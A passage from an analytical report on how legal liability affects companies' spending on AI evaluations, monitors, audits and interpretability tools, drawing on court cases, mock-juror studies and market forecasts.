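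For most deployers today, the first mistake looks more likely, because courts have few rulings and hardly any customs to apply. The second should become more common in fields where lawsuits are frequent and awards are large.

### Evidence and lost customers

So far the example has counted only the errors that the monitor prevents. With the certificate already in place, the company still expects to pay $30,000 for the errors that the monitor misses. If the company can reduce that amount by more than half by using the monitor's records as evidence of care, the monitor is worth its price again.

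Records can also help the customer's claim against the company. Without the certificate, the company expects to pay $60,000 for the same errors. If logs of earlier failures increase that sum by half, the company loses its whole gain from the monitor. Chan (2026) points out in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* that AI developers can design the record on which their future liability depends, so a log may not be neutral evidence.

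Errors may also drive customers away. If each one costs the company $1,000 in future profit, the 60 errors prevented are worth $60,000, and the monitor breaks even without any lawsuits. With the 30% claim rate and the certificate in place, it breaks even at $250 per error. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) treats these losses as a main reason for firms to invest in safety, using the example of travel agencies whose chatbots give customers unqualified legal advice. In Tsoy's model, competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with lower accident costs takes business from its rivals. This may still be too little to protect customers, whose direct losses are left out of the model's main measure of welfare.

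Customers can punish only the errors they know about. Shavell finds that when buyers can observe each firm's risk, firms take the right amount of care even without liability. When buyers know only the industry's average risk, a firm that spends money on care cannot charge more for it, and without liability no firm takes any. A customer deciding whether to trust a chatbot's answer about refunds usually cannot observe that firm's risk. An employer's customers may never learn how it treats job applicants, so the risk of losing business gives it little reason to check its screening software.

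### A loss larger than the company

In a different version of the example, the chatbot makes no small errors but has a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 million loss, and every victim would claim. A chatbot that can act on customers' accounts might cause such a loss by sending out thousands of wrong payments. The expected harm is still $500,000 a year, and the monitor still prevents 60% of it by cutting the chance to 0.4%.

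If the company has only $5 million in assets, it can't pay more than that. Its expected liability without the monitor is $50,000 a year, and the monitor would save it $30,000 of that, half the monitor's price. Under strict liability, the company needs more than $10 million in assets before the monitor pays for itself. Economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*. A negligence rule reduces the problem somewhat, as Shavell explains, because a careful firm avoids liability altogether. If a court would accept the monitor as sufficient care, a company with more than $6 million in assets would buy it.

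Liability insurance would not necessarily fill the gap. In Shavell's example, a person with $10,000 has little reason to insure against a $100,000 liability, because most of the premium would cover losses he could not have paid himself.

The problem matters most for small deployers and for start-ups that sell AI services. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* finds it acute among AI legal services because many providers are young companies with little money. Large companies face it too if the harm is big enough. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, argues that courts could award punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to disaster, but accepts that this fails for risks that give no such warning. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* is more pessimistic, arguing that managers tend to set extreme risks aside because the potential cost is so large.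 The threat of lawsuits therefore gives little reason to expect deployers to guard against their worst possible failures.

### When the vendor could fix the fault for less

Suppose 20 companies like the first one use the same chatbot, and its vendor could prevent the same 60% of errors by retraining the model for $200,000 a year. If the deployers are liable, each may buy its own monitor, at a total cost of $1.2 million. Each would be better off paying the vendor $10,000 a year to retrain the model.

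In Tsoy's model, the vendor negotiates fees separately with each customer and receives only part of the value of a safer model, so it may invest too little even when its customers would collectively be willing to pay for more. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) find that if buyers can't see how much the developer has invested in accuracy, it can't charge more for a better model, and a developer with no liability invests nothing.

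The second obstacle is less serious for a deployer that evaluates the chatbot itself and can refuse to renew the contract if the error rate rises. De Chiara and colleagues cite earlier work by Hay and Spier in which making only users liable works perfectly if they can pay and can observe how much the manufacturer invests in safety. Evaluations are therefore worth more than their direct effect on errors, because they also let deployers reward vendors for improvement.

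De Chiara and colleagues model a professional, such as a doctor, who receives a recommendation from an AI system and can pay to check it, though the check sometimes misses an error. If the professional is liable, she checks and acts as society would want, but the developer does nothing to improve the system. If the developer is liable, it improves the system, though by less than it should, and the professional may check too little. They conclude that the professional should be liable only when liability makes her check and checking is critical. As the technology becomes more accurate, checking matters less and the case for developer liability gets stronger. Professionals who care about their reputations may also check without a legal threat, which further strengthens the case for developer liability.

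Who is liable affects which tools companies would buy to avoid liability. A liable deployer has reason to buy runtime monitoring and to test the systems it rents, while a liable developer has reason to test the model before release and to use interpretability tools, which most deployers can't run. If lawmakers follow De Chiara and colleagues and move liability towards developers as models improve, deployers' demand for monitors could fall even while total spending on safety rises.

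Both companies can usually do something to reduce harm, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that any party left without exposure will invest too little. But if the invented company and its vendor each pay half of every claim regardless of fault, the company's expected liability falls from $150,000 to $75,000, and the monitor again saves it only $45,000. A fixed half share therefore has the same effect on the company's budget as the worthless certificate. Logue proposes in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that manufacturers and deployers pay for physical injuries without proof of fault, so how they split the cost would matter a great deal.

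According to Shavell, negligence handles shared responsibility better because a careless company pays for the whole loss if everyone else was careful. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a variant in Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, which divides responsibility for discrimination claims between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. Under such a rule, buying a good monitor can reduce a deployer's errors and, if the court can tell a good monitor from a bad one, its share of the blame.

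## What each tool does for a deployer that is sued

When a safety tool fails to prevent an error and the victim sues, the tool's records can help or hurt the deployer. During *discovery*, the stage before a US civil trial, each side must hand over relevant records that the other requests. A passenger suing an airline over its chatbot could ask for the conversation, the airline's instructions to the chatbot, its test results and any alerts from a monitor.

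Prompts, outputs and usage logs, like emails, fall under the ordinary rules on keeping and producing electronic documents, according to *Prompts and Production* (2026), a client note from the law firm Spencer Fane. Mondaq's *Is AI-Generated Content Discoverable?* reports that in December 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give copyright plaintiffs millions of chatbot logs with users' identities removed. But plaintiffs usually can't obtain system-wide logs unless the logs bear directly on the claims and the company controls them, according to Arnold & Porter's *Courts Are Starting to Define What AI Discovery Means* (2025). The passenger could probably get the airline's records of similar refund conversations, but not its whole archive.

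### Evaluations

An evaluation prevents harm if the deployer fixes the problems it reveals. If the airline's 500 test questions about refunds produce 20 wrong answers, and the staff correct the chatbot's instructions before release, passengers who ask those questions later should get the right answers.

The dated results are also evidence of care, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no such evidence in Moffatt's case. Test results helped the user of an automated system in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Wisconsin's Supreme Court let a sentencing judge consider a score from COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates the risk of reoffending, although the defendant could not see how the program calculated it. The court relied partly on earlier studies that found COMPAS reasonably accurate. But nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population, and the court required future reports to judges to warn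 of this. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) argue in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that studies of other populations cannot show whether a system worked properly in one person's case. By that argument, a test on the airline's own fare rules should count for more than the developer's general benchmark scores.

A deployer can't show the court only its good results. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a copyright suit, the music publishers' investigators had tested what Anthropic's model Claude would produce. The court ruled in December 2025 that, because the publishers planned to use the tests as evidence, they had to hand over every prompt and output from the investigation, including the unsuccessful attempts. It compared the successful tests to a numerator and held that the other side could see the denominator, as Cox and Dabdoub (2026) explain in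 *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking.'*

By the same reasoning, an airline that told a court its chatbot was 96% accurate would have to hand over the 20 wrong answers, and perhaps the results of earlier, worse test runs. If one of the 20 was about bereavement fares and the airline released the chatbot without correcting that answer, the evaluation could become the passenger's best evidence.

### Monitors and unheeded warnings

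A monitor can block a wrong answer, and its log can show exactly what the chatbot told a customer, which version answered and what the staff did next. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of training slides by the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello, advises health care providers to record inputs, outputs, versions and the reasons for accepting or rejecting each recommendation. Such a log can defeat a false claim or support a defence of reasonable care.

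A monitoring log can also hurt the deployer's defense more than having no log. Suppose the monitor flags the chatbot's answer on bereavement fares on 3 March, nobody reads the alert, and on 20 April the chatbot gives a passenger the same answer. The log proves that the airline had notice of the error and how long it did nothing. It also shows that the missing precaution, reading an alert, would have been almost no burden under the Hand formula. Without the log, the passenger would need expert witnesses to establish these points, and the airline could argue that nobody had expected the error. In the United States, evidence that a company knowingly disregarded a risk can also support punitive damages.

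How much a log can prove depends on choices engineers make long before any dispute. *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026), from the legal technology trade publication ComplexDiscovery, gives several examples. A company may keep logs for 30 days or 400, and it may record every request or one in a hundred. Recording one in a hundred is a sensible way to save storage, but the airline then cannot use its log to show that the chatbot never gave the answer a customer alleges. A log may also record who approved a decision but not how long that person looked at it.

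The missing detail matters because deployers often argue that a human made the decision. State Farm uses almost two dozen automated tools on insurance claims. Two Black homeowners sued it, alleging that it gave Black policyholders' claims extra scrutiny. State Farm replied that employees decided each claim individually, an argument that could stop the plaintiffs from suing as a class. In *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, the insurer said that its nH Predict model only guided decisions about care after a hospital stay. Cen and colleagues explain that this defence let the patients claim breach of contract, because UnitedHealth's policies promised that physicians would decide.

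A log showing that reviewers spent three seconds on each case would weaken either company's defence, while a log of long reviews and frequent disagreement would strengthen it. A deployer that suspects its reviews are rushed therefore has a legal reason not to measure them.

### How mock jurors judge an overridden warning

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues tested how people judge a professional who overrides a correct AI warning. In their study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan and was being sued. The abnormality was a brain bleed for 652 participants and a cancer for the other 682. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of their case, with roughly 130 people reading each version of each case, and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty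 of care to the patient. The table gives the share who answered no, as reported by the radiology news site AuntMinnie in *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What the participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
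| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and half of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain bleed case, a correct AI warning raised the share who blamed the radiologist by almost 17 percentage points compared with no AI. An AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist reduced blame little or not at all. Telling participants the AI's error rate reduced blame in both the brain bleed and cancer cases, but by less in the cancer case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that many people think AI is "magic" and sympathize more with the radiologist when they learn that it makes mistakes.

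Error rates come from evaluations, so these results are good evidence that an evaluation can help a defendant even after the harm has occurred. But a bad error rate also helped, because participants were more forgiving of a radiologist who ignored an AI whose alerts were wrong half the time. If jurors think the same way about chatbot monitors, staff who ignore a monitor will have a better excuse if it raises many false alarms than if it is more precise.

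The team's follow-up, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, gave 282 people another version of the brain bleed case. The AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleed, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. Participants read either that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, or that the radiologist had looked twice, first without the AI and then with it. The study's preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) found a breach of duty when the radiologist looked once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist looked twice.

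The second reading did not help this patient, but it reduced blame to about the level in the earlier study for a radiologist who used no AI. The experiment did not measure whether a second reading might catch errors in other cases. Bernstein describes a trade-off between the extra reading time and the lower legal risk in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026). His co-author Grayson Baird says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients may get unnecessary follow-up tests, a form of defensive medicine, because radiologists fear blame for disagreeing with the AI.

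Physicians judge this way too, not only lay jurors. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) analysed the responses of 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians stood in for the court-appointed medical experts on whom German courts usually rely. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on chemotherapy dosage, and rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7. When the AI recommended the standard dose, German physicians rated accepting the advice 6.03 on average and rejecting it 5.31, while US adults rated them 5.45 and 4.74. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, accepting or rejecting it made no meaningful difference to the ratings. An ignored alert is therefore probably most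 damaging when it matches what careful practitioners already do.

These results are reactions to short written stories. Cheng and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, note that participants in the first study had fewer details than real jurors would. The experiments also did not ask participants to decide on damages. Most malpractice claims settle before any jury hears them, so the percentages would affect what hospitals pay mainly by changing lawyers' guesses about how a trial would go. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out that nobody has shown that a second reading helps when the AI also misses the abnormality. Jurors might also be harsher on a company that leaves its monitor's alerts unread than on a doctor who disagrees with a diagnostic tool.

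With those cautions, the figures allow a rough test of premise 3. In the invented company from the cost example, the monitor cuts expected payouts from $150,000 to $60,000. Suppose that every remaining error comes with an unheeded alert, and that alerts raise payouts by about 30%, as they raised blame in the brain bleed case. The company would then expect to pay about $78,000. With $60,000 for the monitor, its total would be about $138,000, still $12,000 less than if it had bought nothing. Under the same assumption about alerts, any monitor that prevented more than about 23% of the harm would lower payouts, though not necessarily by enough to cover its price. A monitor that works well should therefore reduce legal costs even if its log is damaging, while one that mostly records problems without preventing them could increase those costs.

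### Privilege, deletion and deliberate ignorance

Deployers can try to keep damaging records out of court by involving lawyers. *Attorney-client privilege* protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and the *work-product* rule protects material that a party or its lawyers prepare for litigation. If a passenger threatened to sue, the airline's lawyers could commission tests of the chatbot and would have a good chance of keeping the results confidential. The monitor's everyday logs would not be protected, because the airline keeps them for ordinary business reasons.

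The airline has to choose between keeping an evaluation confidential and using it to prove care. In *Concord*, test prompts that lawyers wrote stayed protected if no testifying witness had used them, but the publishers lost that protection for prompts they had given to investigators or witnesses. A confidential evaluation can still prevent errors if the lawyers let the engineers see it.

Staff can also lose privilege or work-product protection by accident. In *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud defendant used Claude to prepare documents and then sent them to his lawyers. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that neither protection covered them. A week earlier, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, another federal court had protected the AI queries of a woman representing herself. ComplexDiscovery's model essay argues that the two cases mostly depend on different rules, because work product protects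 someone who prepares her own case. An airline engineer who asks a public chatbot why the monitor missed an error might get no protection under either ruling.

A company can also delete logs quickly. This is generally lawful if the deletion is routine, no law requires the company to keep the logs, and no lawsuit is expected. Quick deletion worked for the Canadian government in *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), a challenge to a visa refusal. Immigration officers had used Chinook, software that lays out applicants' details in spreadsheets, and the government deleted the spreadsheets daily. The court did not give the applicant access to the officers' working notes either, and ruled that the technology had not restricted the officer's judgment.

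Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it has a duty to preserve relevant records, so deleting them becomes dangerous. If it destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, a US federal court may tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable. Courts can also override a deletion policy. In 2025 a court ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs even if users had deleted them, although later proceedings ended the broad version of that order. Deletion can also leave the deployer knowing less than its opponent. A passenger may have a screenshot, as Moffatt did, while the airline has no record of the rest of the conversation.

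Failing to monitor can itself be negligent, so a company may not be safer if it avoids monitoring. Mello cites a 2024 restatement of US malpractice law, an influential summary by legal scholars, under which a doctor can't escape liability by showing that many others provide equally poor care. Courts may also hold missing evidence against the party that should have had it. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) sets out the English cases. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had failed to carry out noise assessments that the law required, so the court took a more favourable view of the worker's evidence. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), by contrast, a missing call log did not count against the defendant because he had no duty to keep it.

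A company's legal risk from deliberately staying ignorant therefore depends heavily on whether it has a duty to keep records or check its system. The EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but not before December 2027. Until such duties take effect, an airline that keeps no chatbot logs faces less risk in court than a hospital that keeps no record of why a doctor rejected an AI recommendation.

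### Audits

An audit, like an evaluation, prevents harm only if the deployer fixes the problems it finds. Its main advantage in court is the auditor's independence. Independence mattered to the New Jersey judges in *State v. Pickett* (2021), a criminal case involving TrueAllele, software that interprets mixed DNA samples. They noted that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies supporting the software and had a connection with the seventh, and they granted the defence access to the software's source code.

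An independent audit might have made that harder to justify. But most courts have been less demanding. Cen and colleagues examined 24 proceedings in which defendants sought TrueAllele's source code and found that courts refused to order disclosure in 21. If a court will accept the vendor's own studies, an independent audit adds less to the deployer's defence. The 24 proceedings were criminal, however, and the rules on obtaining evidence are different in a civil suit against an airline or an employer.

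An audit report also gives an opponent a dated list of faults. If the auditors find eight problems and the airline fixes only seven, and the eighth causes the injury, the report is probably more damaging than an ignored alert, because audit findings usually go to senior managers, who can't easily say they never saw them.

Independent examination can also expose faults that nobody outside the vendor suspected. In *Pickett*, the defence pointed to a related DNA program called FST. After a court ordered the release of FST's source code, reviewers found that the program discarded some weakly informative DNA data. This step was not disclosed in the published method and could overstate the likelihood of guilt. A deployer that commissions a thorough audit should expect to fix what the auditors find. If it is unwilling to do that, its safest option is a narrow audit that is unlikely to find much.

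### Interpretability tools

The tools discussed so far record what an AI system did or how people managed it. Interpretability tools can help explain why it produced a particular output. Plaintiffs often lose because they can't explain this. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviewed 51 US decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, and found that plaintiffs who sued over a defect had to show how and why an error happened. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the plaintiffs identified a confusing screen that led physicians to believe they had scheduled a medication when they hadn't, and the court let their claim stand. A patient harmed by a neural network may not be able to identify such a specific flaw.

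Mello concludes in Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) that a poorly performing model nobody can understand is probably less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers would struggle to prove that the opaque model caused the harm. For example, a hospital would pay five claims a year if an opaque model injured 100 patients and 5% of them won compensation, but six if a clearer model injured 60 and 10% won.

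If Mello is right, a hospital that cared only about legal costs would have a reason not to buy interpretability tools. The argument is a lawyer's judgment, though, and no one has measured how often it holds. It also applies only where the victim has to prove how the system failed. Moffatt only had to show that the chatbot's answer was wrong, and a job applicant claiming disparate impact can rely on statistics about who got hired. Berz doubts that courts will let defendants benefit from opacity for long. She argues that English judges can draw inferences against a defendant that could have kept or explained the relevant information. But she does not think algorithmic errors "speak for themselves", so the victim would still have to produce some evidence of fault.

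Like an ignored alert, an explanation could also increase a doctor's exposure to liability. Berz argues that a doctor can have a legal duty to follow an AI recommendation only if, among other things, the doctor can understand in clinical terms why the system made it. An explanation may therefore make it harder to justify rejecting correct advice. It can also make it harder to justify accepting bad advice. A *saliency map*, for example, highlights the parts of a scan that most influenced the model. If it highlights an area unrelated to the suspected disease, a doctor who orders no further tests may be negligent.

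These tools can prove only a limited amount about a single decision. Suppose an employer's screening model rejects a 58-year-old applicant, who claims that age was the reason. The employer could prompt the model to explain the rejection, but the explanation would be weak evidence. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) argues that a model's account of itself shows nothing about its workings until someone independently identifies the relevant internal state and changes it while keeping the prompt fixed. Here, that would mean finding the model's internal representation of age, suppressing it and checking whether the model still rejects the same application.

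Even a careful analysis of a model's internals may not produce a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks on simple logic tasks so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several internal circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. The employer's expert and the applicant's expert might therefore present different explanations that both fit the model's behaviour. Large models leave far more room for such disagreement. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that a method can work in a narrow test and fail in deployment when the evidence supports a different claim from the one the researchers make.

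Cheaper methods can answer much of the applicant's question without access to the model's internals. The employer can change the graduation dates, resubmit the application many times and compare the results, if it still has access to the same version of the model. Popular explanation methods such as LIME also vary the input and record how the output changes. LIME then fits a simple model to the results. Cen and colleagues argue that being able to query a model, together with logs and enough computing power, can sometimes replace access to its internals. But several explanations may fit the same outputs, and changing the dates would not reveal that a model infers age from an old job title.

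Public examples of deployers using interpretability are few, and they have little to do with defending lawsuits. *Customer Stories*, published by Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, describes customers using them mainly to design models, including monitors that run while a model is in use, and to make scientific discoveries. One customer, the Japanese internet company Rakuten, uses probes to detect personal data in text. Goodfire reports that the probes carried over from artificial training examples to real customer data better than the alternatives, although it acknowledges that researchers dispute the value of the technique behind them. The probes are a form of runtime monitoring that can prevent privacy claims, but they do not explain a decision challenged in court.

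### Who holds the weights and the logs

Such probes require the model's weights, which few deployers have. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers has them, but it also needs staff who can use the probes. Other deployers depend on the developer, which may be a defendant in the same lawsuit.

Vendors often hold the logs as well. A deployer may receive only a score or a finished answer, while the vendor keeps the full record of which model version ran, what documents it retrieved and what steps it took. The vendor may delete those records on its own schedule, and may update or retire the model before anyone can examine the version that caused the harm. Cen and colleagues point out that courts also find it harder to compel evidence from a developer that is not a party to the lawsuit. These problems make it harder for victims to prove a claim and for a careful deployer to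 prove its defence.

Mello and Guha advise hospitals to solve this problem by contractually requiring developers to supply information about their data, how they validated the model and how to audit it. In 2024 they thought hospitals had the bargaining power to do so because many AI developers were competing for their business. Some deployers may hesitate to follow this advice because, if the contract gives a hospital the right to the vendor's logs, a court may treat them as records within the hospital's control, and the hospital may have to hand them over to the patient who is suing.

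The airline needs much less cooperation from the vendor to record each conversation itself, along with the date, its instructions to the chatbot and any action staff took. A deployer that buys only for legal protection therefore has more reason to pay for monitoring than for interpretability, especially if its staff will act on the alerts.

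## What deployers buy today and why

Companies already buy assurance, even though few ordinary deployers have lost a lawsuit over AI. If they buy it mainly to reduce their liability, premise 2 is well supported, because they have judged the reduction in legal risk to be worth the price. If they buy it for other reasons, liability is at most an extra motive.

### The size of the market

In the newest official count, the UK's DSIT estimated that 524 firms sold AI assurance in the country in 2024 and generated £1.01 billion of gross value added, the value of their output minus the goods and services they bought from other firms. techUK was still using the figure in June 2026.

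Much of that sum does not come from deployers paying outsiders to check their systems. Only 84 of the firms specialise in assurance, and they generated about £360 million. Another 225 are AI developers, 182 have a wider range of business, and 33 adopted AI and do assurance in-house. For comparison, the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* reports that the UK's whole AI sector generated £11.8 billion in 2024, and its *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) puts cyber security at about £9.1 billion.

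DSIT expected the assurance market to reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at its recent rate. Ten months later the UK government forecast £18.8 billion, assuming that barriers to wider AI use come down. Ministers are promoting the industry, so both forecasts deserve some caution.

Most worldwide figures come from analysts with a commercial interest. Gartner (2026), which sells research to software vendors and their customers, expects companies to spend $2.8 billion on "securing AI" in 2026, 83% more than in 2025. Gartner (2026) separately forecasts $64 billion of spending on AI models and platforms this year, so companies would spend roughly four cents on securing AI for every dollar they spend on models and platforms.

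These totals depend heavily on what they count. Gartner's $2.8 billion includes $275 million for AI governance platforms, which companies use to track their AI systems and document compliance. Six months earlier, Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) had forecast $492 million of spending on AI governance for the same year. Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024) projected a world market of $276 billion by 2030, but that figure combined technology for alignment, security, auditing, authentication and risk management. None of these figures measures what deployers spend to avoid being sued.

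### Four kinds of purchase

Monitoring software is the easiest purchase to identify in spending figures. Gartner's forecast for 2026 includes $508 million for AI application security, $433 million for AI usage control, which governs how employees use AI services, and $251 million for AI gateways. A gateway sits between a company's applications and the models they call, so it can record or block what passes through. Most of these products look for attacks, leaked data and unapproved tools, so they would not automatically catch an error such as an airline's AI giving a wrong answer about bereavement fares.

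In *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* (2026), Jacob Pratt reports from a summit in Glasgow that monitoring after deployment is the service clients request least from independent assurers. Pratt works for Partnership on AI, one of the summit's hosts. His report is consistent with Gartner's numbers if companies buy monitors as security software, run them themselves and seldom pay anyone to check that they work.

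Testing services are harder to count because neither DSIT nor Gartner gives them a separate total. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, based on interviews with assurance providers in 2026, describes some of the work. One client of Humane Intelligence, an evaluation company, is an insurer whose AI agent judges whether a customer's challenge to a decision is valid. Another wanted to know whether an AI assistant in a car would distract the driver.

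Audits range from a full technical examination to a review of policies. DRCF's *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024) reports interviews that British regulators held with audit providers. Larger providers tended to offer the full technical audit, while smaller ones often sold a "hands-off" review of governance. In DSIT's research, 94% of the British business leaders had heard of compliance audits, but only 35% had heard of red-teaming. A deployer that wants protection quickly will probably start with a product it has heard of.

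Interpretability barely appears in market figures. Gartner's forecast has no line for it, although some spending on it could fall within the $1.4 billion labeled "other". Companies do pay Goodfire for interpretability, mostly to build better models. If deployers are buying it to prepare for lawsuits, they are spending too little to show up in these figures.

### Reasons for buying

In Britain, DSIT found that most users of assurance want to limit reputational risk, and many of the providers the DRCF interviewed said this was their customers' main reason for buying it. Those providers also saw foreign regulation, such as the EU AI Act and New York's law on bias audits, becoming more important. The evidence dates from 2024, and much of it comes from sellers describing their customers. None of it shows what share of buyers were worried about being sued.

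Reputation and liability overlap, though. Air Canada lost $812 in Moffatt's case, but newspapers around the world reported the ruling. A lawsuit makes a failure public, so a company that buys assurance to protect its reputation may be partly guarding against that publicity. Liability could therefore increase demand by more than the payouts alone would. But a company worried about its reputation wants something it can show people. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups looked for shortcuts such as familiar brands and certification marks, so this motive favours a certificate over a monitor that customers never see.

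Gartner attributes the fast growth in its August forecast to security concerns. An attack costs a company money whether or not anyone sues, so it's not surprising that companies spend more readily on stopping attackers than on checking AI answers.

In February, Gartner attributed spending on governance software to regulation and expected AI rules to cover 75% of the world's economies by 2030. Companies buying for that reason may be early, since the EU AI Act's logging duty for deployers of high-risk systems will not apply before December 2027. They might also stop buying if lawmakers delay the rules again. Liability under existing law already applies, so it does not depend on a future start date.

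Customers and investors can ask for evidence too. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thinks companies may adopt assurance voluntarily to win customers' trust and show investors that they have reduced the risk of costly failures. Partnership on AI expects pressure from buyers to help persuade developers to let assurers examine their systems, but thinks governments may have to act as well.

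Deployers also want AI products that work. Gartner finds that companies are looking harder at whether their AI spending produces measurable results, which they can't determine without testing. That wish may be the strongest motive for many deployers, but they often do the testing with their own staff, so little of this demand shows up in sales figures.

People in the assurance business mostly expect legal pressure to come later. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that the legal impetus "is going to start generating demand pretty soon". At one Glasgow summit workshop, 52% of participants called low demand one of the field's biggest gaps. When Pratt and his colleagues asked which policies would raise demand, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose more transparency, such as incident reporting. Fewer chose insurance or legal protection for assured systems,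 which Pratt thinks may be because people understand them less well.

Premise 2 can be true even if reduced liability does not cover the full cost of a tool. In the cost example, a $60,000 monitor paid for itself only if the invented company's customers recovered at least 20% of their losses. Suppose the company already runs a gateway for security and can add a check on refund answers for $15,000 a year. If the check prevents the same $300,000 of harm, it pays for itself once customers recover 5% of their losses. Liability is more likely to influence what a company adds to a tool it already has than to persuade it to buy its first one.

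### How many hospitals test their AI

US hospitals provide a good test, because they face malpractice suits and a government-funded survey covers their use of AI. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI linked to their patient records in 2024, for instance to estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate. The table covers the hospitals that used it.

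| What hospitals did | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least a few for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested at least a few for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Evaluated or monitored all or most models after launch | not asked | 58% |
| Evaluated or monitored at least a few after launch | not asked | 79% |

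An earlier study by Paige Nong and colleagues, published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, used data from 2023. It found that 61% of hospitals tested their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota, where Nong works. These rates are close to the 2023 rates for testing all or most models, so comparing Nong's 61% with the 82% for 2024 would wrongly suggest that testing rose by a third. Hospitals that already tested some of their models began testing more of them, while the share that tested any barely changed.

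Hardly any hospitals said they did no testing. Most of those that didn't report testing answered "don't know", and the share giving that answer was 15% for accuracy and 18% for checks after launch. The respondent was typically the chief information officer, and a hospital whose chief information officer can't say whether anyone tested its AI is in a weak position in a malpractice suit. About half the hospitals surveyed responded, and their answers don't show how thorough the tests were.

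Hospitals' testing of AI models seems to follow their resources more closely than their legal exposure. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that Nong and colleagues found testing was more likely at hospitals that had higher margins, belonged to larger health systems or built their own models. Chang and colleagues also found less local testing at small, rural and independent hospitals. A small rural hospital can be sued over a missed diagnosis just as a large city hospital can, yet it is less likely to test the software that contributed to the error.

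Other explanations are possible. Large hospitals have more money to lose in a lawsuit, which fits the judgment-proof problem. Government-owned hospitals also test less, and state law often caps the damages they pay, though many of them are small too. The survey did not cover hospitals' reasons, so it can't show whether they test out of fear of lawsuits or concern for patients. It does suggest that the threat of lawsuits, which hospitals have faced for decades, does not lead all of them to test, and that a greater threat may not lead hospitals without the staff for testing to start.

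### Every test starts from scratch

Hospitals that want outside help will find a young market. Girish Nadkarni of Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, says in Fathom's *The Missing Layer* that he doesn't think anyone has a complete assurance framework yet, because AI systems change so fast. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the assurance provider Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she has to help every client define good performance because no clear standard exists. For a car company, her staff first had to turn a worry about distracted drivers into something they could measure.

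Custom tests suit the client but are expensive, and no one can compare their results with one another. If two firms test two airline chatbots and report error rates of 2% and 4%, an insurer or corporate customer reading both reports cannot tell whether the second chatbot is worse or its testers asked harder questions.

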